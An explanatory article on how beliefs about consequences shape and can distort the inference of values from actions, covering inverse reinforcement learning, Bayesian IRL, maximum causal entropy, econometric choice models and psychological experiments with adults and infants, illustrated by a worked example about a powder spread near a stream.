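# Inferring Values from Actions: How Beliefs About Consequences Shape the Result and Lead It Astray

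## What an observer needs to know to infer values from actions

Inferring values from actions means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. People do this to one another all the time. Economists do it with records of purchases and journeys, and machine-learning researchers write algorithms that do it with recordings of human behaviour. The observer (the person or algorithm doing the inferring) looks for wants that would explain the action of the actor (the person, animal or machine being watched). The answer depends on what the actor expected the action to bring about, which the observer almost never sees.

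Suppose someone is spreading white powder along the bank of a stream. An observer believes that the powder raises the fish's chance of dying from 0.3 to 0.9. The effect of an action (Δ) is the change it makes to the probability of an outcome, compared with not acting, so the observer believes that Δ = +0.6. In fact, the powder protects the fish and lowers their chance of dying from 0.3 to 0.1, so the real effect is Δ = −0.2.

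Value (u) is a number for how much the actor wants an outcome, and it is negative if the actor wants to avoid it. Here the outcome is the death of the fish, so u = +1 if the actor wants them dead and u = −1 if the actor wants them alive. The observer sees the actor use the powder and concludes that u = +1. If the actor knows what the powder does, the correct value is u = −1, and the observer has mistaken someone looking after the fish for someone poisoning them.

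### Four versions of the same effect

There is one powder in this example, and there are four answers to the question of what it does to the fish.

| | Meaning | At the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | What the action does | Δ = −0.2 |
| Actor's belief | What the actor thinks the action does | −0.2 if the actor knows the powder; the observer cannot see this |
| Observer's belief | What the observer thinks the action does | +0.6 |
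| Attributed beliefs | What the observer assumes the actor thinks the action does | +0.6 if the observer assumes that the actor agrees |

A *consequence model* is a set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. The actor and the observer each have their own. "Attributed beliefs" are the observer's guess at the actor's model.

Only the attributed beliefs enter the inference. The actor chose the action by combining a want with a belief about effects, so the observer has to hold a belief fixed to solve for the want (the next section does the arithmetic). The only belief available for this is the one the observer has attributed to the actor. Neither the powder's real effect nor the observer's own opinion of it is used. Suppose a river warden knows that the powder protects fish but has just heard the actor boast of having bought poison. The warden's own belief is Δ = −0.2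 and the attributed belief is +0.6, so she concludes that the actor wants the fish dead. That conclusion seems right, and she reached it by setting aside what she knows about the powder.

Most observers have no overheard boast to tell them what the actor believes, so they usually assume the actor shares their own beliefs. It is easy to do this without noticing. An observer who thinks the powder is poison sees somebody poisoning a stream, and never considers that the actor might have a different view of the powder.

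The shortcut works as long as the actor and observer agree about the effects, even if both are wrong. If someone gives another person a harmless powder, believing it is poison, an observer who shares that belief will still correctly infer the intent to poison. The shortcut can fail when they disagree. The observer may be wrong about the effects and assume the actor shares the mistake, as on the footpath, or the actor may be wrong while a better-informed observer assumes the actor knows the truth.

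Experience does not reliably correct an actor's false beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents revise their causal beliefs, describes a "steady state" in which the feedback from an agent's best action fits what the agent already believes. This can happen even when the belief is false, and the agent then has no reason to revise it or act differently.

### The same problem in symbols

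A single act with a single outcome needs only Δ and u. Most behaviour comes in sequences, such as a drive to work or a game of chess, and researchers describe those with a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields that infer preferences from such sequences, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both start from the same ingredients:

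- S, the states that the world can be in (at the stream: fish alive, fish dead).
- A, the actions open to the actor (spread the powder, leave it in the bag).
- P(s′ | s, a), the *transition function*, also called the dynamics: the probability that state s′ follows when the actor takes action a in state s. This is a consequence model in technical dress. For dead fish after spreading powder, it is 0.1 in reality and 0.9 in the observer's mind.
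- r(s, a), the *reward function*: a number for each state, action or transition that represents what the actor values.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that the actor takes action a in state s. It is a complete description of behaviour with no reasons in it. The reasons come in through the total reward that the actor expects from an action:

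Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward that the actor can expect from s′ onwards. Q therefore depends on the transition function P. Since actors plan with the effects they believe their actions have, an observer who wants to reproduce the actor's Q needs the actor's P, even if it is wrong.

Real people do not always take the option with the highest Q, and two people in the same state often do different things. The usual allowance for this is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

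π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β is the actor's *decisiveness*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so the observer learns nothing about what the actor wants. As β grows, the actor more reliably picks the option that looks best to the actor. Economists call the same formula multinomial logit and write 1/σ for β. In their models the actor always picks the best option given circumstances that the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. In machine learning, the policy itself is random.

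Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) algorithms start from a record of states and actions and search for a reward function that would make the recorded behavior sensible. What counts as sensible depends on the model of choice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) names perfectly optimal choice and softmax choice as two models that IRL algorithms commonly assume.

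The inference can go wrong in two ways before the observer sees any data. The observer's model of how the actor chooses may be wrong, which is called *misspecification*. Or the actor's values may not be *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the second problem as a key issue because many reward functions can fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since it gives the actor no reason to prefer any option.

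Researchers typically give an IRL algorithm the real transition function, or their best estimate of it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate the real dynamics from the actor's "internal" dynamics, meaning the actor's own consequence model. They point out that most IRL algorithms set the two equal, and so learn incorrect rewards from people who act sensibly on false beliefs about how the world works. Economists call this assumption, that the actor's subjective probabilities match the actual ones, *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. It is still implicit in algorithms that learn directly from recorded transitions without an explicit transition function. It may well be false even for experts. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who argue that professional tennis players play suboptimally because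 of distorted beliefs.

An algorithm can therefore have a perfect model of the world and still misjudge what the actor values. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person must choose between two short movements, one towards the left edge and one towards the treasure. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and therefore prefers the move to the left. An algorithm that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that the person knows this too, can conclude that the person sees a large reward at the left edge. Unlike in the footpath example, the observer here understands the world better than the actor does.

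### Ends, means and side effects

In the stream example, only one outcome is at stake. Actions usually have several, so people who spread the same powder, all believing it will poison the fish, can have different attitudes to the fish dying. An angler with a grudge wants them dead for its own sake. A fishery owner wants them dead in order to claim on the insurance. A gardener wants to kill the weeds on the bank and foresees that the fish will die too, but would rather they didn't.

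These attitudes lead to different actions when circumstances change. The owner would leave the powder in the shed if paid anyway. The gardener would accept a weedkiller that spares the fish if offered one. Neither offer would change what the angler does.

When an action affects several outcomes, its appeal is the sum of Δ times u for each outcome. For the gardener, a large positive term for the weeds outweighs a negative term for the fish. An observer who leaves out the weeds can explain the action only by the fish, and so gets the sign of u for the fish wrong. The owner, by contrast, values dead fish as a means to the insurance money. That value is the amount by which the owner thinks dead fish raise the chance of a payout, multiplied by what the payout is worth to the owner. Wanting something as a means therefore depends partly on a belief about its effects, and an observer can get that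 belief wrong just as easily as the belief about the powder's effect on the fish.

Marklund and Van Roy give an example from chess. A player whose sole goal is to win will often try to capture the opponent's queen, so an observer could easily conclude that the player values capturing queens. But the player wants the queen only when taking it seems likely to lead to a win. A machine that had learned to value the capture for itself would go after queens even in positions where doing so loses the game.

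### Copying behaviour and explaining it

Economists met this problem well before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. This idea lies behind *revealed preference*, the practice of inferring preferences from choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson's approach was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. The stream example illustrates one reason not to follow it, since the same choice reveals opposite preferences under different beliefs, and the definition therefore has to take the actor's beliefs into account.

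In machine learning, Ng and Russell had two reasons for inferring rewards. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find the reward function that an artificial agent needs but its designers often cannot write down. The reward for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but there is no obvious formula for cleaning a table. Since people can clean tables, perhaps an algorithm can work out the reward by watching them.

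A machine that only has to do what people already do can learn without inferring what they want. *Imitation learning* fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions were good or anything about what the actor believed. Even a method that infers a reward function may not need to find the right one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, although it may never recover that function. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be speed and distance from the car ahead. If the learner accumulates the same expected amount of every feature as the expert, their expected rewards are equal whatever the weights are.

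*Preference learning* aims to recover the reward function itself, mainly because a reward function can guide behaviour in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged robot "ant". An ant that had learned by imitation failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs, but one with a reward function that they had separated from the original dynamics developed a new crawling gait. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) relied on the same advantage in a study of Danish car taxes, which have been high for so long that past behaviour gives little evidence of what a cut would do. They estimated what car owners want and then computed how the market would respond to other tax rates.

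Inferring people's values might also let an AI system do better than the people who supply the data, whereas imitation would at best match them. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) uses that name for learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system could pursue it more capably than humans do. In the discussion below the essay, Shah adds that improving on people requires a good model of the mistakes they make. False beliefs about consequences are one large class of such mistakes.

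At the stream, a machine that imitates the actor spreads the same powder, and the chance that the fish die falls to 0.1 regardless of what anyone believes about the powder. A machine that learns the actor's preferences and has the right explanation can look for something that protects the fish even better. If it adopts the explanation of the observer on the footpath instead, it concludes that the actor wants dead fish. Knowing more chemistry then makes the outcome worse, because once the machine finds out that the powder protects fish, it will stop using it and choose something that kills them.

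## Calculating a value from a believed effect

The observer on the footpath has a belief about the powder and has seen someone spread it once. To infer a value from this, the observer lists the values the actor might have, works out how likely each one makes the action, multiplies that likelihood by how plausible the value was beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir worked this out for sequences of actions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which gave *Bayesian IRL* its name. They wanted a probability for every candidate reward function because a typical record of behaviour holds too little information to single one out.

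### One sighting at the stream

Suppose the actor either wants the fish dead (u = +1) or wants them alive (u = −1). The observer initially assigns a 5% probability to u = +1, since few people poison streams. The attributed effect is Δ = +0.6, and the actor's decisiveness is β = 3.

The actor can spread the powder or leave it in the bag. Some fish may die either way, but that part is common to both options and cancels, so the gap between the two Q-values is just Δu. Under softmax choice, the log-odds of acting are therefore βΔu, or equivalently:

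P(spread | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔu))

At β = 3, the observer expects someone who wants the fish dead to poison them with probability 0.86, and someone who wants them alive to do so with probability 0.14. The second probability is above zero because softmax actors sometimes make mistakes.

| Candidate value | Prior | Chance of spreading | Prior × chance | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = +1 (wants them dead) | 0.05 | 0.858 | 0.043 | 0.24 |
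| u = −1 (wants them alive) | 0.95 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.76 |

So one sighting takes the observer from 5% to 24%. An observer who started at 50% would have reached 86% on the same evidence.

With more actions and richer reward functions, the calculation becomes:

P(R | s, a) ∝ P(R) · ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R, T)

R is a candidate reward function, P(R) is its prior, and the product runs over every recorded state-action pair. Multiplying the terms is valid only under some assumptions about the actor. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the actor is pursuing the reward, rather than, for example, experimenting to see what happens, and follows the same policy throughout. T is the transition function that the observer attributes to the actor. Many papers leave it out of the notation, but *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it explicitly because its actor performs the task under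 several transition functions.

A full record of behaviour also includes what happened after each action, and the probability of those outcomes also depends on a transition function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this probability normally cancels in the rescaling because, with T fixed, it is the same for every candidate reward function. T then affects the result only through Q, where it represents what the actor expected.

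So if the observer returns to the stream the next day, finds the fish in excellent health, and adds this to the record, the answer is still 24% as long as T stays fixed. *Walking the Values* has an appendix that also treats T as unknown, and there the fish's health would affect the answer. But the healthy fish are evidence about the powder, and they bear on the actor's beliefs only if the observer assumes that the actor knows what the powder does.

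### Adding up sightings

Repeated sightings are easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of u = +1 divided by the probability of u = −1. Each sighting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances of spreading, which is 0.858/0.142, or about 6. For u = ±1 this ratio is always exp(βΔ), so in logarithms the update is a plain addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + βΔ

Each time the actor leaves the powder in the bag, the observer subtracts βΔ instead. The table shows the observer's probability that the actor wants the fish dead, first using the effect the observer mistakenly thinks the actor expects, and then using the effect that an actor who knows the powder actually expects.

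| Times the actor spread the powder | Attributed Δ = +0.6 | Attributed Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 24% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.9% |

The numbers in the mistaken column also change much faster. The larger the effect an observer attributes to an action, the more each sighting counts, so an observer who mistakes a mild treatment for a strong poison ends up both wrong and confident. More sightings don't help, because the observer interprets each one using the same mistaken Δ.

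The observer also can't make up for a wrong Δ by being careful about everything else. β and Δ appear only as a product, so believing that the actor is twice as decisive has the same effect on the odds as believing that the powder is twice as strong. If the observer sets β low, they still move towards the wrong answer, but more slowly.

The observer may want to act on these probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the *average* reward function, which weights each candidate by its probability. After one sighting, the average value of dead fish is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, and a machine designed to help the actor would still protect the fish. After two sightings, the average is about +0.32, and the same machine would start to kill them.

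### Values of any size

People want things more or less strongly, so u should be able to take any value. Suppose the observer visits the stream many times and counts how often the actor spreads the powder. Write Δ_A for the effect that the actor believes in and Δ̂ for the effect that the observer attributes. The log-odds of the actor's spreading are βΔ_A·u. The observer looks for the value û that reproduces them, which means solving βΔ̂·û = βΔ_A·u. If the observer has β right, it cancels:

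û = u · Δ_A / Δ̂

An actor who knows the powder and wants the fish alive has Δ_A = −0.2 and u = −1. With β = 3 the log-odds of spreading are 0.6, so this actor uses the powder on about 65% of visits. What the observer makes of that frequency depends entirely on Δ̂:

| Attributed effect Δ̂ | Inferred value û | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1 | Correct |
| −0.1 | −2 | Twice as fond of the fish as in reality |
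| −0.01 | −20 | Obsessed with saving the fish |
| +0.01 | +20 | Obsessed with killing them |
| +0.6 | +0.33 | Mildly in favour of killing them |

Halving the attributed effect doubles the inferred value. If the powder hardly does anything, only a very strong want could explain why someone uses it so regularly. As the attributed effect approaches zero, the inferred value grows without bound, and if the attributed effect has the wrong sign, so does the inferred value. Perhaps surprisingly, the gross error in the last row gives a less extreme value than the tiny error in the row above.

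More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. With an attributed effect of +0.6, the estimate after 100 visits is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.12. After 1,000 visits, the estimate is still 0.33, but the standard error is about 0.04.

When u can take only two values, the observer could still notice a mistake. Someone with u = +1 who believed in an effect of +0.6 would spread the powder on 86% of visits, but the actual frequency is 65%. When u can take any value, the observer lowers û until the predicted frequency matches the actual one exactly, so no mismatch remains to reveal the mistake.

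A prior can keep the estimate from growing without limit. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several priors for the reward in each state. A uniform prior between −Rmax and +Rmax keeps the estimate within that range. Gaussian and Laplacian priors, which suit problems where most states hardly matter to the actor, pull it towards zero. They also mention a completely flat prior for people who don't want to choose an Rmax, but it doesn't limit the estimate. None of these priors corrects a wrong sign.

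A second problem with small effects is that choices carry little information about the value behind them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how sensitive the actor's behaviour is to changes in the reward under given dynamics. Where the sensitivity to part of the reward is zero, no number of demonstrations will reveal that part. In the one-outcome case, the sensitivity is proportional to Δ², so if the effect is halved, the observer needs roughly four times as many visits for the same precision.

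Villin and colleagues use this by letting the algorithm choose the dynamics under which the expert next demonstrates the task. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But their expert always acts on the true dynamics, so the algorithm knows what the expert believes. Picking an action with a large effect is a good way to learn about someone's values only if that person knows the effect is large.

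If the observer also has the wrong β, the formula gains a factor equal to the actor's real decisiveness divided by the assumed one. This error is fairly harmless because it scales all inferred values equally, which preserves the trade-offs between them. Errors about effects usually distort those trade-offs. Suppose the gardener cares about both weeds and fish, and the observer has seen enough different weedkillers in use to tell the two wants apart. If the observer is right about the effect the gardener expects on weeds but always assumes half the effect the gardener expects on fish, the observer will infer that fish matter twice as much relative to weeds as they do to the gardener.

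### Actions that pay off later

Often the observer sees only the start of a plan. Suppose the powder is in a shed, fetching it takes the actor 0.1 in effort, and the observer has to leave after seeing the actor walk to the shed. The walk does nothing to the fish. To explain the walk, the observer must consider what the actor expects to do with the powder and what effect the actor thinks that will have.

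The equation for Q handles this through V(s′), which depends on the best action available in s′, whose value depends on the states it leads to, and so on. This recursion is the *Bellman equation*, and it makes the value of the first step depend on every attributed belief about later steps.

At the shed, only one step remains. Having the powder is worth Δu or zero, whichever is larger, because the actor can always leave it in the bag. With the attributed effect of +0.6, someone who wants the fish dead gains 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fetching the powder, and someone who wants them alive loses 0.1. Under softmax choice with β = 3, they fetch it with probabilities 0.82 and 0.43, so seeing the walk raises the observer's probability that the actor wants the fish dead from 5% to 9%. For a second observer, whose attributed effect is −0.2, the same walk lowers that probability from 5% to 4%. The two observers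 agree about everything that has happened so far but disagree about the effect of something the actor has not done yet.

In longer plans the beliefs multiply. Suppose a goal is ten steps away, the actor thinks each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and the observer assumes that the actor thinks 0.95. The actor expects the whole plan to succeed 35% of the time, while the observer's figure is 60%. By the ratio formula, the inferred value of the goal is then only 58% of the true one, even though no single belief was off by more than 0.05. (Theorems on the worst case come later.)

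Larger problems also make it impossible to list all the candidates, because a reward function over N states is a list of N numbers, each of which can take any value. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm therefore moves randomly through the space of reward functions, comparing the current one with a neighbour at each step. Each comparison needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the total used for rescaling. But it must find the best policy under T for each reward function it visits, which takes most of the computation.

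They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using somewhat suboptimal simulated actors. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. But the actors and the algorithms all used the same dynamics, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when actors have false beliefs.

### Three models of choice

So far the actor has been a softmax chooser. IRL researchers also use two other models, and the choice between them changes how much the observer can conclude from the walk to the shed:

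| Model of choice | Wants the fish dead, if attributed Δ = +0.6 | Wants the fish dead, if attributed Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 8.7% | 4.0% |

An *optimal* actor never makes mistakes, so a single action rules out every value that would have made something else better. Ng and Russell start from this model. When the reward depends only on the state, the surviving reward functions are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each alternative action. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives them in terms of costs. For a list of rewards r, they become:

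(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here P* contains the transition probabilities under the actor's chosen actions, Pₐ contains those under the alternative a, and I is the identity matrix. The consequence model supplies every coefficient of r. For a single act with a single outcome, the condition reduces to Δu ≥ 0, so the observer learns the sign of u but not its size. The model is also brittle, because if the effect is not zero, an actor who spreads the powder on some days but not on others must have u = 0.

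Many reward functions usually satisfy the inequalities, so Ng and Russell need a further rule to choose among them. Ramachandran and Amir show that, for a fully known, optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The algorithm therefore has an implicit prior, which Rawat and Rust interpret as an assumption that rewards are sparse, with only a few states that matter.

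The *softmax* model of Bayesian IRL allows for mistakes, but slightly inconsistently. Rawat and Rust point out that its Q-values come from the ordinary Bellman equation, which assumes the best choice at every later step. The actor may therefore make a mistake at the shed today, but plans as if they will make none at the stream.

*Maximum causal entropy* removes the inconsistency. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, begin, as Abbeel and Ng did, with the feature totals from the actor's record. Many policies would produce the same totals, and they select the most random one, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond the data. The result is again a softmax policy, but with a different value for later states:

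V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

This "soft" value replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, and restoring the maximum gives the ordinary optimal policy. The soft value is always at least as large as the value of the best single option. For someone who wants the fish alive and thinks the powder is poison, holding the powder has a soft value of 0.05, while the ordinary equation gives zero.

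An earlier version of the method, from 2008, maximised the randomness of whole trajectories, including the randomness that comes from the world. According to Rawat and Rust, this creates a bias towards risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain. The 2010 version is "causal" because it conditions each action only on what the actor could have seen by then.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect recordings of hovering. Another method, which searched for a cost function that would make the recordings optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function existed. Ziebart and colleagues' method performed at least as well as the recordings by the original standard. It also assumed that the helicopter's dynamics were known.

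Economists had already derived the same equations in a different way. John Rust developed *dynamic discrete choice* models in the 1980s from Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. These models add a "shock" ε(a) to the reward r(s, a) of each option to represent circumstances that only the actor can see. At the stream, a shock might be rain or a sore back. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve with a long right tail (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities and the expected value of a state are exactly the softmax formula and the soft value above. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL and these models are mathematically equivalent under that assumption. Fitting either by maximum likelihood means adjusting the reward until the predicted feature totals match the observed ones.

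The shocks also explain the extra 0.05 better. An unforeseen reason to use the powder might come up tomorrow, so having it is worth a little even to someone who doesn't expect to use it. In the machine-learning version, the actor gets a bonus for acting randomly, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about that.

Choice data can't show which story is right, since both predict the same choices, but the difference could matter a good deal when a machine acts on the result. A helpful machine should spread the powder if the actor left it in the bag by mistake, but not if the actor left it there because of the rain. Neither story accounts for a false belief about the powder. The shocks average out over many visits, while a false belief biases every choice in the same direction, and an observer who has the wrong T will attribute that bias to what the actor wants.

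## How people infer values, and where their knowledge of effects comes from

Psychologists had a theory of this inference decades before they tested it with equations. In *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), Jones and Davis proposed *correspondent inference theory*, which explains how people infer someone's intentions from an action, and lasting traits from those intentions. The observer compares the effects of the chosen option with those of the rejected ones and looks only at the effects that differ, because an effect shared by every option can't explain the choice. Before inferring an intention from these effects, the observer has to assume that the actor knew the action would have them and was able to bring them about. Like the equations, the theory therefore starts from beliefs that the observer attributes to the actor.

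Suppose a customer in a garden shop reads the labels of two weedkillers and buys one of them.

| Effect | Product bought | Product rejected | Can it explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds die | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer pays | £8 | £8 | No |
| Fish in the stream die | Probably | Hardly ever | Yes |

The products differ only in their effect on fish, so the observer concludes that the customer wants the fish dead. If the product bought had also been cheaper, the observer couldn't be sure whether the customer chose it for the price, the effect on fish, or both. If neither label had mentioned fish, the customer could not have foreseen the difference, so the purchase would be no evidence about the customer's attitude to fish.

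Softmax choice gives the same rule. The log-odds of buying one product rather than the other are β times the difference between their sums of Δ·u, so anything the two products share cancels out.

The formula also shows how much a second reason matters. Suppose the prior is still 5% and β is still 3, and the product bought raises the fish's chance of dying by 0.6 more than the other one does. Suppose also that a difference in price is worth 0.8 to any customer, whatever they think of fish.

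| Price of the product bought | Probability that the customer wants the fish dead |
|---|---|
| Same as the other | 24% |
| Lower | 7% |
| Higher | 56% |

Someone who wants the fish alive would still buy the cheaper product about 65% of the time, so buying it is weak evidence. The same person would pay extra for the deadlier product less than 2% of the time.

### Testing the arithmetic on people

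Correspondent inference theory had no complete list of principles and no way to settle conflicts between them. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, argue that observers don't need such a list. They propose that observers have a rough model of how people choose and use it to work backwards from a choice to the preferences that would have led to it, a process they call *inverse decision-making*. Their version uses softmax choice and Bayes's rule, and treats an option's value as the sum of the values of the things in it.

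In their first experiment, 85 undergraduates each received 47 cards. Each card showed one or more options and marked the one that somebody had chosen. For 43 students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. The other 42 saw sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate shock X. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not fitted the model to the rankings.

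They also tried using only part of Bayes's rule. One version ranked each choice by how probable it would be if the person liked X best. Its correlation with the students' ranking of sweets was −0.51, so it tended to reverse their order. It treated a forced choice as excellent evidence that the person liked X best, because someone offered a single bag is certain to take it. Another version ranked choices only by how surprising they were, and its correlation was 0.74. It went wrong on cards where every bag contained X, because a choice could be surprising without revealing anything about X.

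The rival explanation is that people use rules of thumb, such as "the more bags someone turns down, the more they must like X". Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and fitted a regression to most of the cards. On cards left out of the fit, its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, well below the inverse model. A regression designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, the latter almost as good as the inverse model's 0.90.

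The results for individual students were also less clear than the averages. In the shock condition, a rule with a single feature matched or beat the inverse model for 21 of the 39 students analyzed, although the researchers gave the rule an advantage by fitting it to each student's own answers. The best feature varied from student to student. People probably reason in something like the inverse way about things others enjoy, but the evidence is weaker for things others put up with.

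A second experiment addressed a puzzle from 1974. The psychologist Newtson had studied two principles for judging from a choice whether someone likes a particular thing. The evidence is stronger when the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and when the rejected options have more attractions. These principles can conflict. Suppose Rachel chooses a bag containing only sweet X over two bags that each contain one other sweet, while Lee chooses a bag containing X and A over two bags that each contain a different pair. Rachel's bag has fewer other attractions, but Lee gave up more. Newtson found that people saw stronger evidence in simpler choices, like Rachel's, and his principles could not explain why.

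The inverse model can. If Rachel and Lee both like X as much as anyone could like a sweet, no other single sweet can beat Rachel's choice, but a pair of other sweets can still beat Lee's choice of X plus a mediocre A. Liking X therefore makes Rachel's choice more predictable than Lee's, although the two choices are equally probable when nothing is known about their tastes. Jern and colleagues tested eight such comparisons online with 160 people, 20 per comparison. On average, people's judgments agreed with the model in all eight, including this one.

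The third experiment, with 30 people online, tested whether observers expect others to choose perfectly. Participants took repeated choices as stronger evidence, as they should if choices are partly random. If Rachel always picked what she likes best, seeing her make the same choice again would add nothing. This partly supports giving the actor a finite β, at least for choices between sweets. Jern and colleagues doubt that people would expect the same randomness from someone choosing between $10 and $20.

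In all three experiments, participants knew exactly what each option contained and had no reason to think that the person choosing didn't know this too. The results are therefore about how people use Δ once they know it.

### Inferring value from cost

The customer who paid extra for the deadlier weedkiller gave the observer better evidence than the one who saved money. People seem to use costs like this from very early on. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), propose that human social understanding rests on treating other people as intuitive maximisers of utility. In its simplest form, this means that an actor pursues the goal for which the reward minus the cost is greatest:

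U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

R(S) is how much the actor values reaching the state S, and C(A) is the cost of the action A that leads there. An observer usually knows neither for certain. Someone who doesn't climb a hill to pick apples may not care for apples or may have a bad knee. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, a 2015 conference paper, reports that a Bayesian model that infers costs and rewards together fits people's judgments better than one that only infers goals.

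Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this on 80 babies. The babies watched animations of a round character that could approach either of two others, a square and a triangle. It jumped a low wall to reach the square but refused to jump a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium wall but refused a tall one. (The researchers varied which target was which; the pattern of costs is what counts.)

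These four events show that the character values the triangle more than the square. It refused to jump the medium wall for the square but jumped the same wall for the triangle, so only the triangle was worth the effort of that jump. Counting successes wouldn't reveal this preference, because the character reached each target once and refused each target once.

The babies then saw the character choose between the two targets on flat ground. Babies tend to look longer at events they did not expect. These babies looked for about 28 seconds when the character chose the target it had put less effort into reaching, compared with 22 seconds when it chose the other.

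A baby might instead have noticed that the character jumped higher or moved faster for one target. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the walls with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different widths. The babies again looked longer at the unexpected choice: 31 seconds versus 27 with the ramps, and 23 versus 17 with the gaps.

The difference across the three experiments was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and individual babies varied a great deal. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect in all but the first experiment. They also compared several computational models of these results and of earlier infant studies, including models that relied on a single cue or on only cost or only reward. Only a model with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all the results.

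The animations also made it easy to assume that the character knew what it was doing, because it looked up at the wall or ramp, or across the gap, before going ahead or turning back. Without that look, a baby would have had less reason to infer a preference from a refusal, since a character that hadn't noticed the wall's height could not have weighed it against anything.

### How observers know what actions do

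A baby can reason this way only if it knows that a tall wall takes more effort to jump than a low one. Ten-month-olds cannot jump over walls, so they haven't learned this by jumping. Liu and colleagues do not settle where this knowledge comes from. The babies might generalise from their own efforts, such as lifting an arm against gravity, they might learn from watching other people, or the system behind this reasoning may guide their understanding from the beginning. It is also unclear whether babies understand effort in psychological terms, as tiredness, or in physical terms, as force applied over a distance.

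Liu (2021), in a thesis on infants' understanding of other people's actions, proposes that even younger babies, three-month-olds with no experience of reaching for things, are unsure whether reaching is an intentional act that causes anything. One way to give them that experience is with sticky mittens, which let them pick up toys before they can grasp. Liu asks whether babies could learn that reaching makes good things happen without this kind of training. If they can, first-hand experience is useful for learning about effects but not essential.

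Experience also teaches adults to pay attention to different things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two drivers. Someone who has driven a lot in North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while someone used to southern California may tend to overlook it. The researchers simulated drivers on a small grid where a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drove straight over two patches and risked hitting parked cars, although the best available route avoided that risk. An observer who learned about ice in North Dakota, and assumes the driver has thought about it too, could mistake this for indifference to crashing. The example is only an illustration, and the study did not measure how real drivers from these places behave.

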